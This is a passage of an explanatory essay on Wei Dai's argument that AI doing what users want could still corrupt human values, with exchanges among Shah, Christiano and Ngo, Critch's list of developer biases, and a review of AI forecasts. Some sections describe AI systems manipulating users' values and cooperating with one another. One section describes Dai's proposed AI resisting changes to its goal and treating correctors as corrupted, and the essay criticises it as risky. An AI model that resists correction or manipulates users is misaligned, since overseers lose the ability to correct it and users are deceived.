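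The second premise is more controversial. Dai compared people to image-recognition programs, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Dai suspected that human values have similar weak points, and that people judge sensibly only in a small range of possible situations. An AI that searches for whatever its user will like most could then find the options the user misjudges most, much as the agent in the cleaning example found the most corrosive product.

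Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's four-area risk scheme, thought the comparison between people and image-recognition programs was weaker than it looked. He argued that people can reason explicitly, which has worked in environments very different from the one humans evolved in, whereas the programs fail on pictures very close to those they learned from. Dai replied that some arguments are wrong but extremely persuasive, and that people have exploited this weakness in one another, as in Nazism and cults. An AI could search for such arguments much harder than any person can.

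The third premise is about relative speed. Dai imagined a world that has not yet invented nuclear weapons, and an aligned AI that is excellent at designing them but only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone might prefer that nobody build them, but if several nations had this AI, they would probably get the weapons long before they learned to live with them safely.

Dai also worried that some ways of aligning AI would mainly speed up work on questions whose answers are easy to check. Computer scientists rank certain problems by how their questions combine "there is" and "for every". Solving a puzzle means showing that there is an answer that passes a quick test. Finding a plan that survives every objection is harder, because the plan must pass a quick test for every possible objection. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" moves a problem higher in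 the ranking. Dai feared that philosophical questions, including what is worth wanting, are high in the ranking or outside it. This is only an analogy, because nobody knows how to state those questions in this form.

One commenter challenged the fourth premise, arguing that if people do not want AI to corrupt their values, an aligned AI should know this and be clever enough to avoid it. Dai answered that some users will not care about the danger, and their AI may not care either. Even a careful AI will need to ask its user some questions about their values, and the way it asks could change the user's mind. It also has to be cautious enough to avoid corrupting those values without being so cautious that it never acts.

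If the values of the person directing an AI had become corrupted, their errors would also be hard to recognise. They may know all the facts, reason well and still approve of what the AI does, although their earlier self would have been appalled.

Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation by other people's AI. An AI can easily measure whether it has changed someone's values, so it can learn to manipulate people well. Teaching an AI to protect its user is much harder, because it has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Shah saw this as one case of conflict between AI systems that serve different people. Dai replied that the systems might cooperate, but that the terms would probably favour people with simple values and no doubts about them. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah (2018) found this plausible but was not confident of it.

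### Instinct or reflection?

Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter called cousin_it disagreed, arguing that reflection is dangerous and instinct is the safeguard. Someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, even though they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

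Dai replied with an example where instinct gives little guidance. You are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Would it be wrong to shut the game down? Does it matter whether you save it first or plan to resume it? What if you can't save it but could recreate the same creatures later, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

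Another commenter tried to answer using a view of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and perspectives. On that view, you may shut the game down if you save it and might resume it one day. Dai objected that this ignores what the creatures experience. An observer following this view should preserve a creature for what it knows even if it were suffering terribly with no end in sight.

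The exchange partly supports Dai's second premise, because intelligent people disagreed about the answers and had no agreed way to settle them. But disagreement is not corruption, and people who realise they don't know the answer may at least hesitate. Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction.

### Train the supervisors, or help the users?

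Shah's preferred remedy was to train the people who supervise AI until they no longer have these problems. Every AI would have at least one highly trained supervisor and would learn from them to consider whether people are ready for a technology before providing it. Dai pointed out that this would give the supervisors enormous power, which might corrupt them, since they would presumably also have to stop anyone else from running an AI without the same training. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but was not sure it ruled the idea out.

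Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered Shah by distinguishing the people who train an AI to be helpful from the people who use it to get what they want. In Christiano's own proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, people work with AI assistants on hard questions, and a new AI is trained on the results. Careful selection and training could make the people in that process more reliable. It would not help the users, who bring their own wishes and weaknesses, and no supervisor can take their place. A well-trained supervisor could teach the shopkeeper's agent to mention the load on the data service, but the shopkeeper would still decide what the shop is for.

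For users, Christiano suggested researching what corrupts people's values, building AI that better helps people work out what they want, and choosing safer default settings for technologies that could manipulate them. He expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen before then.

### Asking people who do not exist

Dai proposed having the AI serve idealised humans instead of actual ones. In one version, exact computer simulations of people's brains would live together in a safe and familiar virtual world, where nobody could manipulate them and nothing strange would happen before they were ready. The AI's final goal would be whatever these simulated people would conclude after long reflection.

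Nobody can run such a simulation, so Dai added a shortcut. The AI would start by learning from actual people, because what they say is the best available evidence of what the idealised people would say. Once it became powerful enough, it could work out the idealised people's conclusions more directly, and could stop relying on actual people if they had become corrupted by then.

Shah doubted that people in a sheltered world would understand the situations they were judging. He mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Christiano and Dai replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought they needed, when they felt ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection.

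Christiano reported Vladimir Slepnev's point that idealised people might realise they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result, and Dai's point that they might look after themselves at the expense of the real people they represent. Another commenter observed that an AI may predict idealised people inaccurately, and that even accurately predicted ones would have ordinary human weaknesses outside their safe surroundings. The idealised people may also disagree with one another, or reach conclusions that depend on which experiences they have first.

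The proposal also makes mistakes harder to correct. Dai wanted the AI to protect itself from actual people from the start, in case they became corrupted in ways it could not yet detect, and to resist attempts to change its final goal. If the AI had misjudged what idealised people would want, it would treat everyone who tried to correct it as corrupted. Dai's AI could overlook something that matters, as the hotel agent overlooked wheelchair access, but nobody would be able to overrule it. Until we can check the AI's predictions about idealised people, this seems riskier than leaving fallible people in charge.

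### Where the argument fits

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, noticed at a conference in 2019 that people gave very different reasons for working on AI safety. He listed six, including Dai's.

| Reason for concern | Does it still apply if AI does what people want? |
|---|---|
| An AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal would seize control | No |
| Nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal | No |
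| AI systems that do not put human values first come to run the economy | No |
| People would not use great power well over the long term | Yes |
| People use AI to build destructive weapons, manipulate others or run projects that fail | Yes |
| AI will have very large effects, so it is worth studying how to steer them | Yes |

The right-hand column is not Ngo's, but it shows why Dai's argument matters here. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not answer it.

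Ngo described a stronger version, in which someone's brain runs for a billion years and their values very probably drift in ways their original self would reject. A committee might be steadier than one person, but Ngo knew of no institution he would trust over such periods. He also thought that people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation was stable, and that AI could help to reduce the drift. He later added that he no longer really considered it an AI safety problem. That may be a reasonable way to divide up the research, but it does not reduce the danger. Whether postponement is safe depends on Dai's third premise, because people can wait only if the new situations do not arrive first.

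Ngo also warned that when researchers in the field keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it, they may be looking for arguments to support what they already believe. Dai replied that many of the six arguments had been there from the early days. Ngo's warning still raises the possibility that the people who study and build AI are biased about it.

### Biases among the people who steer AI

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, drafted a list of such biases in 2018 for a long paper on risks to human existence. He picked biases that had replicated well in other settings. A prospective co-author worried that academic AI researchers would not know enough about cognitive science and had the list removed. Critch published it some years later.

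| Bias | What people tend to do | How it could mislead an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimate their own influence on events | Failing to see that nobody could stop a system after its release |
| Scope insensitivity | React little to the size of what is at stake | Treating a global catastrophe much like a local accident |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing project | Continuing with a design that has proved hard to make safe |
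| Mere exposure | Like things more as they become familiar | Trusting a system after months of working with it |
| Optimism bias | Think they are less at risk than others | Assuming that their own system is the safe one |

Some of these biases have extensive evidence behind them. Critch cites one analysis of 208 experiments on mere exposure and another of 53 experiments on the illusion of control. Escalation of commitment is the closest to AI work, because researchers have found it in software projects.

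Optimism bias is more contested. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that common ways of measuring it can show optimism where none exists. Suppose a disease will strike 5% of people and everyone knows whether they will get it. Then 95% will correctly say that their risk is below average.

None of this shows how strongly these biases affect AI developers. A commenter on Critch's list thought it left out the most important one, motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them. The list also leans towards biases that make AI seem safer than it is. Critch chose that focus because he saw no sign that exaggerated fears were holding AI development back. But people also tend to overestimate dangers they can picture vividly, and many films show murderous robots, so listing biases can't establish whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger overall.

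### What the forecasts show

Forecasts allow a more direct test because we can eventually check them against what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with his own predictions and those of various groups.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
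| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
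| Year when AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

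A shared cause, rather than bias, may explain why so many of the errors were in one direction. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, and he often forecast a value about halfway between the faster and slower trends. Suppose the slower trend leads to a score of 20% on each of ten tests and the faster one to 60%. A forecaster who thinks both trends equally likely predicts 40% every time. If the faster trend continues, all ten forecasts are too low. If the errors were independent and each equally likely to be high or low, the chance of all ten forecasts being too low would be 1 in 1,024. Here it is 1 in 2 because all ten depend on which trend continues, so the ten misses are hardly stronger evidence of bias than one.

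The timing of the comparison also matters, because Todd published it in October 2026, when AI had already beaten some year-end forecasts but it was too early to show that any were too high. Todd suspects that his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by December may be too high.

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd, who was more bullish than most on his panel, had expected only 32% for the end of 2026. The two surveys may have scored the test differently, but a gap this wide suggests that the result depends a lot on who is asked. Even so, the largest error in Epoch AI's comparison was again an underestimate, by 20 percentage points on a test of hacking skill.

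Todd admits that, besides being uncertain, he made one mistake. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Psychologists have found in experiments that people have a similar tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Todd had corrected his mistake by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

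Revisions offer a way to separate bias from bad luck. If a forecaster uses all the evidence properly, their next forecast of the same quantity should on average equal the current one:

E[next forecast] = current forecast

Forecasters who already expect to raise a forecast later should raise it now. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both groups expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. Anyone would raise a forecast once after surprising news, but if the same people kept raising theirs year after year, that would be good evidence of a bias.

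Most groups expected too little of AI over these 18 months, probably in part because of a predictable error about growth. This is little evidence about whether people also underestimate the danger, which is the subject of Critch's list. But underestimating progress can add to the danger, because a company that expects slow progress may prepare safeguards for a weaker system than the one it ends up with.

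### How far can experiments reach?

Dai's claim is about decades or longer. No experiment lasts that long, but short ones can test parts of it. Researchers could take moral questions with no agreed answer, have an AI argue for a randomly chosen side, and measure how far people's views shift. If they shift equally far whichever side the AI defends, its success at persuasion is little evidence of which side is right. Following the same people for a year would show whether they return to their earlier views, and whether they do so faster if they wrote down beforehand what would count as a good reason to change their minds.

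The experiments on flattering chatbots, and those in which people absorbed a program's bias, suggest that AI can shift people's judgments within minutes. They used familiar kinds of question, so they don't test the strange situations in Dai's argument. History has examples of new situations, but their effects on people's values are hard to evaluate. After reliable contraception arrived, many people's moral views changed, and people still disagree about whether those views improved. Shah said he expects and wants his stated preferences to change as he learns more, so a researcher who measures a change in values still needs a moral view to decide whether it is corruption.

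Even a perfect result would not reach very far. Suppose 1,000 people use a powerful AI for a month and none of them ends up with corrupted values. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that zero cases among n people is compatible with a true risk of up to about 3/n, which here is 0.3% a month. For one person or institution facing that risk every month for a century, the chance of at least one failure is

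1 − 0.997¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

The experiment would need about 34,000 people and no failures to show that the risk over a century is below 10%. That calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that the month of testing resembles the century to come, which contradicts Dai's third premise. It also treats every failure as permanent. People have abandoned terrible ideas before, so evidence about how often and how quickly they recover may matter as much as evidence about how often they go wrong.
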